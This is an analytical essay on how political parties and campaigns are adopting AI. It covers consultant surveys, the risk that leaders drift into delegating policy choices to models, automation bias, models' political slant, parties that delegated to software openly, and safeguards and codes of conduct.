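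### What campaign professionals reported in 2026

The survey covered by Campaigns & Elections is the most direct evidence that campaigns expect to need AI. Four newsletter authors and consultants ran it online, and 68 campaign professionals responded, split roughly evenly between the parties.

- 87% used AI daily or several times a week.
- 74% thought it would be essential for competing within the next election cycle or two.
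- 23% used it for targeting voters.
- 33% had no policy on how to use it.

The 74% fits anticipatory adoption because it concerns what respondents expect to need, and nobody had shown that AI won their past races. The 23% suggests that most had not yet given AI a role in deciding whom to contact, let alone what positions to take.

With only 68 respondents, each figure could be off by about 10 percentage points even if the sample were a random one of the profession. The respondents were volunteers, and people who read newsletters about campaign technology probably use more AI than their colleagues.

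The AAPC survey is larger and asked some of the same questions a year earlier, when 200 members responded. Its margin of error is about 7 points.

| AAPC members who | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least daily | 34% | 57% |
| Use AI at work at least weekly | 59% | 83% |
| Say it has been very effective in improving their work | 24% | 35% |
| Name brainstorming on message or strategy among its most valuable uses | 27% | 34% |

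Consultants' daily use of AI rose by 23 percentage points in under a year, with no congressional or presidential general election during that time. If use had spread only through losers copying winners, at the rate implied by a half-point advantage, the same rise would have taken about 12 elections. The comparison is loose, because a consultant who uses AI daily relies on it much less than a party that lets it decide strategy. But elections can't have driven an increase this fast. Saved time, sales pitches and expectations explain it much better.

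Daily AI use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%). In the AAPC survey, 85% of consultants expected to use AI more in the 2026 midterms than in the previous election cycle, including 53% who expected to use it significantly more.

The two surveys differ on which models the parties prefer. In the smaller one, 82% of Democrats named Anthropic's Claude and 74% of Republicans named OpenAI's ChatGPT. Katie Harbath, one of the organisers, suggested that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might be part of the reason. In the AAPC survey, ChatGPT came first in both parties. 77% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans used it, while 45% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans used Claude. The smaller survey's ranking is less reliable because it had only about 34 people from each party. In both surveys, the users of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were mainly Republicans. In the AAPC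 survey, 25% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats used it.

If the parties rely on different models, their gains may not cancel out as fully as they do in the payoff table. One supplier might improve or withdraw its model just before an election, which would mainly affect the party using that model.

### Forecasts for 2028

Strategists from both parties expect campaigns to use AI much more in the next presidential election. At a Harvard event covered in *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure* (Pazzanese, 2026), Bill Clinton's former White House political director, Doug Sosnik, said that 2028 would be "the first AI campaign" and compared it to 1960, when television changed how candidates campaigned. Sara Fagen, who held a similar job under George W. Bush, expects that a campaign will eventually be able to press a button and send 20 million voters 20 million different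 campaigns, though probably not by 2028.

Fagen is now a data and technology consultant, so she stands to benefit if campaigns believe this. Even if she is right about the technology, she may overestimate how many votes it would win. Most experiments with AI-written messages have found little or no gain from tailoring them to individuals, so 20 million different campaigns might persuade few more people than one good campaign would.

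Other parts of the forecast are easier to believe. Sosnik expects AI to make advertisements cheaper and faster to produce, which was already happening in the midterms. In August, Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026) noted that fully AI-generated advertisements had become more common in recent weeks and that many media strategists expected the trend to accelerate. Sosnik and Fagen also expect pollsters to test messages on simulated groups of voters who are hard to reach by phone. That is risky because a pollster who can't reach these people can't easily check whether the simulation is accurate.

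### Can organisations change that fast?

Parties may change slowly even if AI improves rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society. Professional norms, regulation and inertia all slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology*, which two of them published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, transformative but still "normal".

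The same AAPC survey shows that much of this daily use is shallow. Three-quarters of consultants used AI for standalone tasks, such as asking a chatbot a question. Only 43% had made it an integrated part of their daily work, 13% were actively using agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and 11% described it as a core component of the services they sold. Individuals had changed their habits within a year, but their firms had changed much less, which is roughly what Kapoor and colleagues would predict despite the rise in daily use.

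They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Choosing a platform is also open-ended, so a sensible party would be slower to trust AI to choose its platform than to write its leaflets.

But Harbath told Campaigns & Elections that people often put campaigns together quickly and shut them down even faster once the race is over. This helps explain why a third of respondents had no AI policy, but it also means a new campaign has few routines to protect. A candidate who starts hiring for 2028 can build the whole operation around AI from the first day. An established party with a congress, a policy forum and union officials can't do that, so organisational inertia should slow adoption much more in Labour than in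 an American primary campaign.

Inertia also does less to stop parties from using AI to choose policies than from using it for most other tasks. To target voters with AI, a party has to clean up its data, buy software and train its staff, whereas a leader who wants to know which housing policy would win the most votes can just ask a chatbot.

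## How advice from a model can become the decision

A party can start by asking an AI model for advice and end up delegating the choice without anyone having decided to. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts "inappropriately delegating decisions" as a form of over-reliance, alongside accepting wrong answers. The Riverside Party, which has to choose between a rent freeze, public building and planning reform, could come to delegate that choice in five steps.

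### Five steps at Riverside

A model's advice starts to become the decision when the model lists the options. A staffer asks it for housing policies that would win votes, and it suggests six. The list omits the public building programme, which most members want. Someone at the meeting notices and adds it, but nobody notices that the list also omits policies Riverside has never discussed. By asking for policies that would win votes, the staffer has also made winning votes the party's aim instead of providing homes.

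The model then ranks the options by predicted votes, and the rent freeze comes top. A ranking can be right even if the numbers behind it are wrong. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven language models on what parties stand for and found that they could put parties in order on an issue but could not identify each party's position on the scale. Planning reform may well be the least popular option, but if the model exaggerates how many votes the reform would lose, Riverside's leaders could reject it even though they would have accepted the actual loss.

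The model soon becomes the party's main evidence. Riverside used to have a poll, reports from canvassers, a paper by housing experts and resolutions from its members. Now the model summarises all four, and the leaders read only the summary. If it exaggerates the anger that canvassers heard about rents, the leaders have no second account to compare it with. The party may also commission fewer polls because simulated voters are cheaper, which leaves it fewer chances to catch mistakes.

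By this stage, disagreeing with the model takes more work than agreeing. Riverside's housing spokesperson, who wants planning reform, has to explain why the forecast is wrong, while colleagues who back the rent freeze can just point to it. The leader also has to think about blame. Suppose the leader values winning at 100, losing after following the model at 0, and losing after overruling it at −10 because of the recriminations. Following the model gives a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 50. If the leader's own choice would raise that chance to 52%, overruling is worth 0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 10 = 47.2, so the leader follows the model even though their own choice is more likely to win. Overruling is the better option only if it raises the chance of winning above 54.5%. In a tied race, that means adding more than half a point to the party's margin.

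Finally, Riverside loses the people who could make judgments without the model. Its pollster retires and the party doesn't hire another. Junior staff used to learn by writing forecasts, but now they edit the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that fluent AI help with knowledge work made people feel they understood a subject well while they learned the least. Two elections later, the leader still approves every policy, but nobody at headquarters knows enough to write the case for rejecting one.

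Each of these steps saves time or money, and none of them needs the approval of a party congress.

### How readily people follow automated advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems the system did not flag. Riverside would make an error of commission by adopting a rent freeze because of a bad forecast, and an error of omission by never considering a policy missing from the model's list.

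Some of the best estimates come from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and estimated that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. If clinicians working alone got 20% of cases wrong, they would get about 25% wrong with bad advice. That is a serious effect in a hospital, but it also means clinicians often resisted the bad advice.

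The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. For Riverside's spokesperson, correcting a suggestion takes extra effort at every meeting. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people who trust automation more than their own judgment are more likely to go along with it, but the evidence on time pressure is mixed. Parties may therefore be no more likely to defer to a model in the last week of a campaign than in the months when they write their manifestos.

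Language models might make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that their advice, unlike that of older systems, comes with a fluent explanation that makes it more believable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An editor can check a leaflet against the party's policy in a few minutes, but a leader can't check a forecast of how voters will react to a rent freeze after six months of attacks.

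These experiments did not involve politicians choosing a platform, and politicians may be harder to sway. An annotator has no stake in which label is right, while a leader who has argued for planning reform for twenty years is unlikely to drop it because of one ranking.

### Counting how often leaders overrule the model

A party that wants to know whether it is still deciding could track how often its leaders disagree with the model and act on their own view. This requires them to write down their choice before they see the model's. The rate of reasoned overruling would then be:

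rate = disagreements in which the leaders kept their own choice and gave a reason / all disagreements

Suppose Riverside's leaders make 40 decisions in a year, and their first choice matches the model's in 24 of them. In the other 16, they switch to the model's choice 12 times and keep their own 4 times, giving a reason each time. They therefore overrule the model in 25% of disagreements. Anyone who saw only the final decisions would know that 36 of the 40 matched the model's advice, but not whether the leaders had agreed with it or given in. When leaders keep their own choice, their reason should come from somewhere other than the model, such as a fresh poll, a vote by members or a principle the party holds.

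There is no single correct rate at which leaders should overrule the model. If the model is right about votes in three-quarters of the disagreements, leaders who care only about votes should overrule it in about a quarter of them, if they can tell which ones it has wrong. Leaders who also care about homes should overrule it more often. It would be a bad sign if the rate fell from 50% to 5% over two elections with no evidence that the forecasts had improved.

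Leaders could inflate the rate at which they overrule the model by rejecting its advice on leaflets, so the party should count policy positions separately. The rate also doesn't show who chose the options, because leaders can reject the model's top recommendation every time and still choose only from its list.

### What is new compared with consultants

Politicians relied on outside advisers long before they had AI, and those advisers had interests of their own. Economists call it an agency problem when someone hires an expert who knows more about the job but wants something slightly different. In *Building a Business of Politics* (2016), Adam Sheingate describes how consultants turned American campaigning into a profitable industry. Media consultants have commonly taken a percentage of what a campaign spends on airtime, which gives them a reason to recommend more advertising.

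Martin and Peskowitz (2018), in *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns*, studied the markups that consulting firms charge on advertising. Inexperienced candidates paid higher markups than experienced ones. Firms working for Republicans charged more than those working for Democrats and put in less effort. A model doesn't take a commission on airtime, though a consultant who uses one still may. But inexperience could be just as harmful with AI, since a candidate who can't tell whether a media bill is reasonable probably can't judge a forecast either.

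AI also differs from consultants in ways that make delegation more likely. A consultant might join a weekly call, while a model can answer every staffer at any hour and so affect hundreds of small choices that no consultant would have seen. Consultants also contradict each other. If Riverside's pollster recommends the rent freeze and its strategist recommends planning reform, the leader has to make a decision. A party that consults a single model has no such disagreement to make its leader think.

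Rival American parties also rarely share consultants, but they often share models, since consultants on both sides use ChatGPT.

### How delegation changes policy

A model can easily score policies by predicted votes, so votes may come to stand in for everything else the party wants. Riverside's leaders want to win partly to get homes built. If they adopt the rent freeze because the model ranks it first, they end up with fewer homes. This could happen even if they all still cared about housing, as long as they kept asking only which policy was ahead.

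Easily measured considerations also crowd out those that are harder to measure. Many people who would live in homes built under planning reform are still children or live elsewhere, so a survey of today's voters doesn't include them. Support for new ideas is also hard to measure, because simulated voters are least accurate on questions that pollsters have rarely asked. A risk-averse model might therefore favour policies with a long polling record, and the party would slowly stop proposing anything unfamiliar.

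If rival parties use similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose a forecaster has a 20% chance of recommending a housing policy that voters will come to hate. If Riverside and Harbour use separate forecasters whose errors are unrelated, the chance that both adopt such a policy is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both follow the same model, the chance is 20%. If both adopted it, voters would have no major party to switch to, and the election result could not reveal the mistake because the winner and loser ran on the same policy.

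Parties might not converge this much, because they can give the same model different aims and each has a history that makes some promises more believable than others. The risk of convergence is greatest if they all ask the model only how to win the next election.

### Where 43 language models stand politically

A model may also bring its own political slant. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 language models on the scales that political scientists use for American politicians and voters. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and answer 46 policy questions as voters. They compared the answers with the records of 1,327 legislators and 16 justices, and with a survey of 60,000 voters.

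When the models voted as legislators, they mostly fell between the two parties. As voters, all of them were on the Democratic side, and several were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. On individual issues, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

Much of this slant seems to come from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after these stages. The models mostly sat near the political centre before, and all three moved left afterwards. AI companies could therefore change the slant, deliberately or not, with each new version.

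The slant also depends on the role a model is playing. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter. A model acting as a campaign strategist might have a different slant from either, but this research did not test that role.

Evidence from Sweden is weaker. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' answers on 97 policy proposals with the positions of the eight main parties in the 2026 election. All six models' answers were closest to the Social Democrats' positions, but the differences between parties were small enough to be due to chance. The answers were also about 1.5 points away from the Social Democrats' positions on average, on a scale from −2 to +2, so even that party could not expect a model's answers to match its positions.

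A model's slant does not necessarily influence people. Aldahoul and colleagues also had 1,523 Americans discuss policies with AI models for three minutes at a time. Models instructed to argue for one side were persuasive, but models left to talk naturally had no detectable effect, whatever their slant. A model advising a party has more ways to influence the result than a chat partner, because it also chooses which options to list and which drawbacks to mention. A conservative party would probably notice if its model kept steering it to the left, but a left-wing party might not, because the advice would sound like what its staff already thought.

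### Parties and candidates that delegated openly

A few small parties and candidates have advertised that they rely on software. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which artists helped to found in 2022, went furthest. Hearing (2022) reports in *A.I. chatbot is leading a Danish political party and setting its policies* that a chatbot called Leader Lars supplied the policies, drawing on 40 years of texts from Danish fringe parties and on conversations with the public. Humans interpreted what it wrote. It proposed a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average salary. When users asked how much taxes would have to rise, it replied that this would depend on the economic situation.

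Japan's AI Party, which has about 30 members, says it entrusts all policy-making to AI and has promised to use it to cut waste from local budgets. In Britain, Andrew Gray stood in a 2023 parliamentary by-election on pledges he drew up with Polis, a program that lets people vote on each other's statements and uses statistics, rather than a language model, to find where groups agree. The following year, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament as "AI Steve", a chatbot that talked to voters on his behalf. Brighton and Hove News' *Election Q&A with Steve AI, the independent candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024) describes a plan for local "creators" to write policies and a separate team of "validators" to vote on them. But Endacott wrote many of the first policies himself, according to Democracy Club's *AI Steve*. He came last of eight candidates, according to UK Parliament's *Election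 for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

Team Mirai, which the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in Japan in 2025, is the only one to have won seats in a national parliament.

| Party or candidate | What software decided | What people decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Party | The policies | How to interpret them | 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed by October 2022, and no place on the ballot |
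| AI Party | All policy, by its own account | Who stood for office | 17th of 56 for governor of Tokyo in 2024, and one seat on a town assembly |
| Andrew Gray | Which statements had broad support | What the statements said and how to vote on them (275 people took part) | 99 votes (0.3%) |
| AI Steve | How to answer voters' questions | Many of the first policies, with later ones for residents to write and approve | 179 votes (0.3%) |
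| Team Mirai | What to ask voters and how to word their suggestions | Which suggestions to accept | 3.8 million votes (6.7%) and 11 lower-house seats in 2026 |

Team Mirai has a chatbot that turns the public's ideas into proposed changes to its manifesto. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the party's first manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, 98% of them through the chatbot, and that Anno decides which to accept. The party adopted 348, of which 190 came from the chatbot. It accepted about 2% of the chatbot's suggestions, but most of the roughly 200 that arrived in other ways. These other suggestions may have included more small corrections, or come from people who knew the manifesto better.

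In the 2026 election, the major parties promised to cut the national sales tax. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions and decided to keep the tax as it was, according to Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026). In an interview for Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), Anno prioritised lowering social security premiums over cutting the tax, to ease the burden on future generations. A model told to maximise votes might well have advised the party to copy its rivals. Team Mirai instead took a distinctive position on the biggest issue of the campaign, and won more than double its target of five seats.

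Anno and the AI Party's "AI Mayor" can be roughly compared because both ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno, who used AI to answer 8,600 questions from voters but wrote his own manifesto, came fifth with more than 150,000 votes. The AI Mayor came 17th. The two candidates differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that voters punish delegation. Gray and Endacott's results don't show it either, since independent candidates for the British Parliament usually do badly. But the five cases suggest that nobody has yet won many votes by promising to let software decide.

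### What could keep people in charge

Party members can resist delegation if they have a formal vote. A congress that wants public building can reject a manifesto built around a rent freeze, whatever the forecast. Factions can resist it too. Supporters of planning reform could ask another model the same question, or give the same model different instructions, and get a different ranking. Riverside's leader would then have to use judgment to choose between the two forecasts.

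However, AI may also strengthen the leader against the members. *AI and the Party* (Yardimci-Geyikci, Correa and colleagues, 2026) lists centralisation among the changes AI is bringing to parties, though it finds that their use of AI is uneven and contested. If only headquarters has the data and software, members have to argue against a forecast they can't reproduce.

Coalition bargaining limits delegation in countries where parties govern together. A partner wants to know which promises Riverside will insist on and which it will trade, and will be wary if Riverside's position changes with each new forecast. Riverside could still ask a model what to offer, but its leaders would have to say in the talks what they want besides votes.

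Leaders' convictions may be the strongest obstacle to delegation. Politicians who will ignore their own party's advice on a subject they care about, as Trump did on immigration, will also ignore a model's. They may be much less stubborn about bus fares or the order of topics in a manifesto, so delegation is likely to start with matters that no leader or faction feels strongly about.

Voters' distrust of AI is a weaker safeguard than it seems. People dislike it when campaigns contact them through chatbots, and Gray said that many of those who messaged him thought he was a bot. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes a workshop where participants heard survey evidence that people trust AI more than their political leaders, though they don't trust AI companies. Voters also can't punish a leader for following a model's advice if they can't tell it happened, and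 a leader who adopts the rent freeze because a model ranked it first gives the same speech as one who believes in it.

These obstacles are weakest for an American candidate who has few fixed policy views, no party congress to persuade and no coalition to negotiate.

### The case for listening through AI

Better information about what voters want could also make parties more representative. Politicians often misjudge public opinion. Broockman and Skovron (2018) found that American state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. If a model corrected such errors, policy might move closer to what people want, and parties might pay more attention to groups that rarely attend meetings or write to politicians. On this view, leaders represent voters better when they trust a model's estimate of public opinion over their own instinct.

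Team Mirai's interviews show how this might work. People had completed more than 8,200 of them by December 2025. The AI interviewer asks people for their reasons and about specific cases, which a poll rarely does. One 40-minute session was about reducing the size of parliament. The participant dismissed questions about the details and said the cut mattered because it would show that politicians could reform themselves, a reason that a yes-or-no question would not have revealed.

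Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he uses the interviews to discover a range of views, not to count votes, because people choose whether to take part. The software still influences what he hears. It condensed more than 36,000 messages about the size of parliament into 13 findings, and he is unlikely to see anything it left out. Some participants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's workshop raised the same worry about AI interviewers in general, because the interviewer determines what to ask and how to report the answers.

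The case for AI is strongest when voters have settled views that politicians have misread. It is weaker on housing, where most people in the American surveys wanted rent control but held their beliefs about the housing market weakly. An accurate reading of their opinions would favour the rent freeze. A party that thinks voters are wrong about what would lower rents can represent their interest in cheaper housing by arguing for planning reform and accepting defeat if it fails to convince them. A model can help make that argument, but Riverside's leaders have to decide whether the policy is worth the risk of losing.

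## What parties can do to keep the decision

The Riverside Party lost control of its housing policy in the five steps described earlier by taking a series of convenient shortcuts, such as letting a model list the options and then summarise the evidence. Party rules could block most of these, though a third of the campaign professionals in one 2026 survey had no policy on AI. The six practices below look promising, but the evidence for them is indirect because the best studies of automation bias involved clinicians and annotators. A party that adopts them should also watch for signs that they are failing.

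### Deciding first and asking afterwards

Riverside's leaders should write down what the party wants before anyone asks a model how to win, and the statement has to rule something out. The rule suggested earlier, at least 50,000 more homes for a loss of at most half a point of vote share, rules out both the rent freeze and planning reform, while a promise to "put affordable homes first" rules out nothing. Writing the statement means the party will argue over its aims months earlier than it otherwise would, and will have less freedom to change course later. The practice fails if the leaders lower the 50,000 after seeing the rent freeze at the top of the forecast.

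People should also draft a position before they see the model's. The housing spokesperson, the pollster and a few members might spend a week writing down their preferred policy, their reasons and how many votes they expect it to win or lose. They would then read the model's advice and note what they change. This takes staff time and requires the party to keep employing people who can do the work, which is a large part of the purpose. It may also improve the forecasts. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments were more accurate when combined with human predictions, but combining them doesn't help if the humans have already copied the model.

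Any of the drafters can consult a chatbot at home without anyone knowing. Warning signs include a draft that follows the model's answer point by point and a draft that shrinks from four pages to one line as the campaign gets busier.

### Checking the model's advice

Riverside could put the same question, with the same background papers, to models from different companies. This adds little to the bill. If the models disagree, the leaders have to think for themselves. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models learn from much of the same text and may share errors. Suppose each model has a probability p of recommending a policy that voters will come to hate, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both do so is:

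P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 20%, as in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.5 raises this chance from 4% to 12%. The second model would then catch 40% of the first one's mistakes instead of 80%. A party should worry if its models almost never disagree, or if a staffer asks one of them to merge all the answers into a single recommendation.

To learn how far to trust a model, staff can score its forecasts on elections and referendums held after its training, when it can't have memorised the results. They would save each forecast with its date and the exact version of the model, do the same for their own forecasts, and later compare the two:

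skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error / staff's mean squared error)

A skill score of zero means the model did as well as the staff, and a negative score means it did worse. Suppose the model predicts that two referendum proposals will get 58% and 44% of the vote, the staff predict 53% and 49%, and the proposals get 50% and 46%. The mean squared errors are 34 for the model and 9 for the staff, so the model's skill is −2.8.

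Two proposals are far too few to judge by, and finding enough results is much harder than scoring them. An election shows how many votes Riverside won with planning reform, but not how many it would have won with a rent freeze, so it can't directly test the comparison that matters most to the leaders. Referendums on single policies are a better test where a country holds them. A party that switches to every new release will also rarely have a record for the model it is using, and without one it is relying on the model's reputation.

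### Overruling the model and adopting the platform

Riverside has to log its leaders' choices and reasons to track how often they overrule the model. Logging takes a few minutes per decision. The log could also reduce the fear of blame that makes leaders defer. In the earlier example, that fear made overruling the model worthwhile only if it raised the chance of winning from 50% to more than 54.5%. If a party committee had accepted the leader's reasons beforehand, and this cut the harm of recriminations from 10 to 2, the threshold would fall to 51%.

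A leaked log could seriously damage a party. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged that he used AI tools for a "second opinion" on policy. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, published on Schneier on Security, reports that opponents attacked him scathingly and the story made headlines around the world. Riverside might therefore keep its log confidential until after the election and then show it to the party's executive. If every reason in the log is "political judgment", somebody probably filled it in afterwards.

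Members or their delegates should make the final choice, with the alternatives in front of them. Under German law, party congresses already decide on programmes. Riverside's congress would see the rent freeze, public building and planning reform, each written up by a supporter, along with the forecasts and the model's record. Delegates would also need the right to amend. Without these safeguards, a leader can hold a vote and still control the result, as in the Five Star Movement's online ballots.

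This practice has the most serious drawbacks of the six. It takes months, it may cause a public row, and activists may choose a policy that loses votes. Harbour will also hear about any forecast that several hundred delegates have read. The vote has become a formality if the alternatives are clearly weak, or if the congress approves the leader's first choice every year by a huge majority. American candidates have no party congress to consult. The nearest equivalent might be a panel of local supporters whose objections the candidate promises to answer in writing.

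### Collecting proposals with Polis and Decidim

A party can also use software to find options that neither its leaders nor a model would have listed. On Polis, which Andrew Gray used for his by-election pledges, people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, but can't reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Apart from a small correction for statements with few votes, it scores each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agrees with it.

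Suppose 1,000 people take part in Riverside's consultation, and the software finds one group of 800, mostly renters, and another of 200, mostly homeowners.

| Statement | Renters' group | Homeowners' group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freeze rents for five years" | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| "Build public homes on council land" | 70% | 60% | 68% | 0.42 |

A simple count puts the rent freeze first, while the Polis score puts public building far ahead. Favouring compromise over the larger majority is a political choice, so the party should make it knowingly instead of accepting the software's default.

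Decidim, an open-source platform that began in Barcelona in 2016, lets people post proposals, comment on them and support them, and organisers can publish a reply to each one. It does not need AI, but a language model could summarise thousands of proposals for staff by grouping similar ones. That summary would need checking too. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than how to judge whether a summary of a political debate reflects all opinions.

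Whoever sets the question strongly influences the answers. "How can we keep rents down?" invites people to propose a rent freeze, and "How can we get more homes built?" invites planning reform. On Polis, organisers usually write the opening statements and can reject later ones. Riverside could have supporters of each housing policy write a third of the opening statements.

The results also depend on who takes part. A tenants' union could send thousands of members to the website, and if homeowners stayed away, the software would have no homeowners' group to score. A safer method is to accept proposals from anyone, then put a shortlist to a random sample of members or voters.

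Reber describes a French project that hopes to use AI to help citizens identify the ten priorities they most agree on before a presidential election, so that parties can take them up. But he thinks most such platforms amount to an "engineers' democracy", which improves surveys without getting people to deliberate. That seems a fair criticism of Polis, where nobody has to answer an objection. The lack of deliberation matters less if a party congress debates the proposals afterwards.

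Schneier and Sanders are surprised that candidates and parties use these tools so little. One possible reason is that leaders who ask the public for proposals have to explain publicly why they rejected most of them.

### What existing codes cover

Parties and consultants in several countries have already agreed rules on AI, mostly about what voters see.

| Code | What it restricts | What happens after a breach |
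|---|---|---|
| American consultants, 2023 | Deceptive deepfakes, even with a disclaimer | The association can sanction members |
| Five Swiss parties, 2023 | Undeclared AI in images and audio, and any AI-made images or audio in negative campaigns | Not specified |
| Six German parties, 2024 | Unlabelled AI images, video and audio, fake statements by rivals, and targeting by sensitive data such as religion | Party managers raise it with each other |
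| Four Quebec parties, 2026 | Deceptive content, fake accounts, unlabelled AI messages that no person has checked, and use of personal data without consent | The party removes the content |

The American rule comes from the AAPC (2023), and the Swiss one from GRÜNE's *KI-Kodex* (2023), a joint declaration with four other parties. The German rules are part of a wider pact on fair campaigning, the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024). Two Montreal organisations that promote responsible AI, IVADO and CEIMIA, wrote the Quebec code, *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l’utilisation de l’IA* (2025).

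None of the four limits how a party chooses its policies. The Quebec code comes closest, with a preamble that welcomes technology that helps parties find out what voters expect, but it sets no rule about it. Its labelling rule also shows how little a formal sign-off may mean, because a message needs no AI label once a person has approved it, however brief the review.

Codes elsewhere have a similar focus. Dutch parties and online platforms drew up a voluntary code on the transparency of political advertisements, described in *Het dossier microtargeting*. International IDEA's *Code of conduct for 2024 European elections* (2024) mentions AI as a means of deliberately deceiving the public. Media Monitoring Africa's advice to parties, *Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023), has sections on human oversight and dependency, both of which a code on policy choice would need to cover.

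The Quebec parties did not agree on what they had promised. When they endorsed the code in August 2026, the governing Coalition avenir Québec said it had committed not to use AI during the campaign, according to IVADO (2026). Québec solidaire's spokesperson also spoke of an agreement not to use AI for electoral purposes, while the Liberals said Quebec should fully embrace the opportunities AI offers. The code allows parties to use AI. Even a complete ban during the campaign would not affect most platform writing, because parties do it beforehand.

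### Which safeguards cost votes

Riverside could adopt most of the six practices without waiting for Harbour. Independent drafts, a second model and a record of past forecasts should all help it catch mistakes, which may win it votes, and keeping a confidential log has almost no downside.

Sticking to written aims can lose a party votes. By choosing public building over the rent freeze, Riverside gives up 0.8 points of vote share, or 1.6 points of margin if Harbour gains every vote it loses. If the race would have been tied with a rent freeze, and the margin is uncertain by 5 points, Riverside's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 37%. Riverside accepts this loss because it wants homes built, and a party that had never used AI would lose the same votes by making the same choice.

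A members' vote is the hardest practice to keep up under competition, because a rival whose leader can change policy in an afternoon will react faster. Reacting quickly may help less than leaders think, since voters don't notice most changes of position and think less of candidates who switch.

Two further steps would be risky for a party to take alone, so it would want its rivals to promise the same. A party that stopped using AI forecasts altogether when choosing positions would give its rivals any advantage the forecasts provide. If Riverside published the log during a campaign, opponents could criticize its leader as Kristersson's opponents criticized him.

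### Agreements between rivals

Suppose Riverside and Harbour agree not to use AI for platform strategy. In the earlier example, each party scored 50 if neither used AI, 49 if both did, and 53 if it was the only one. A party that cheats therefore gains 3 points at each election until its rival finds out, and after that both use AI and score 49. Cheating doesn't pay if:

q ≥ 3 × (1 − δ) / δ

- q is the chance at each election that the rival discovers the cheating.
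- δ is how much a leader values the next election relative to this one, from 0 to 1.

A leader with a δ of 0.9 will keep the agreement if the chance that cheating is discovered is at least one in three. With a δ of 0.8, the chance must be at least three in four. Below 0.75, even certain discovery isn't enough, and a leader who expects to lose the job after one defeat may well have a δ that low. The scores are invented, but the problem would remain with other scores, because the agreement saves each party only the small cost of using AI, while cheating could win an election.

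Existing agreements also tend not to include every party. In Germany, the AfD was not involved and the BSW refused to sign, according to The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024). Two large Swiss parties stayed out of the 2023 code. One of them, the Swiss People's Party, asked who would monitor it, as The Swiss Times' *Rules for Interacting with Artificial Intelligence by Political Parties* (2023) reports. In Quebec, the Parti Québécois was ready to accept rules in March 2026 if the Conservative leader, Éric Duhaime, did too, according to a La Presse headline listed with Régis, Gagné and Dilhac's *Proposed code of conduct for the use of AI* (2025). The Parti Québécois later signed, although Plante (2026), in *Déceler l’intelligence artificielle dans la campagne électorale au Québec*, reports that the Conservatives did not. The Parti Québécois risked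 little by signing a code on deepfakes without them, but it would have risked more by promising to give up forecasts.

The Swiss People's Party had a point about monitoring, though outsiders can check content fairly well. International IDEA's *Albania breaks new ground with first digital campaigning code* reports that all the major parties in Albania signed a code before the 2025 election. A network of investigative journalists then monitored their social media campaigns and presented its findings in June, according to International IDEA's *Monitoring Code of Conduct on digital campaigns in Albania*. But monitoring can expose a practice without ending it. The University of Amsterdam's *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) reports that researchers tracking AI-generated posts by Dutch parties and candidates found that 90% of this content had no label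 during the 2026 local elections.

Outsiders can't check in the same way who chose a policy. Three days before Quebec's election in October 2026, Duhaime admitted using AI to write his latest book. The Canadian Press' *Conservative leader admits to using AI to write book* (2026) quotes him as saying that it helped to structure his thoughts but the ideas were all his. According to 98.5 Montréal's *«Je trouve que c'est de la fraude intellectuelle»* (2026), AI had written 62% of the text. Software can estimate how much of a text AI wrote, with some error, but it can't show whether the ideas were Duhaime's.

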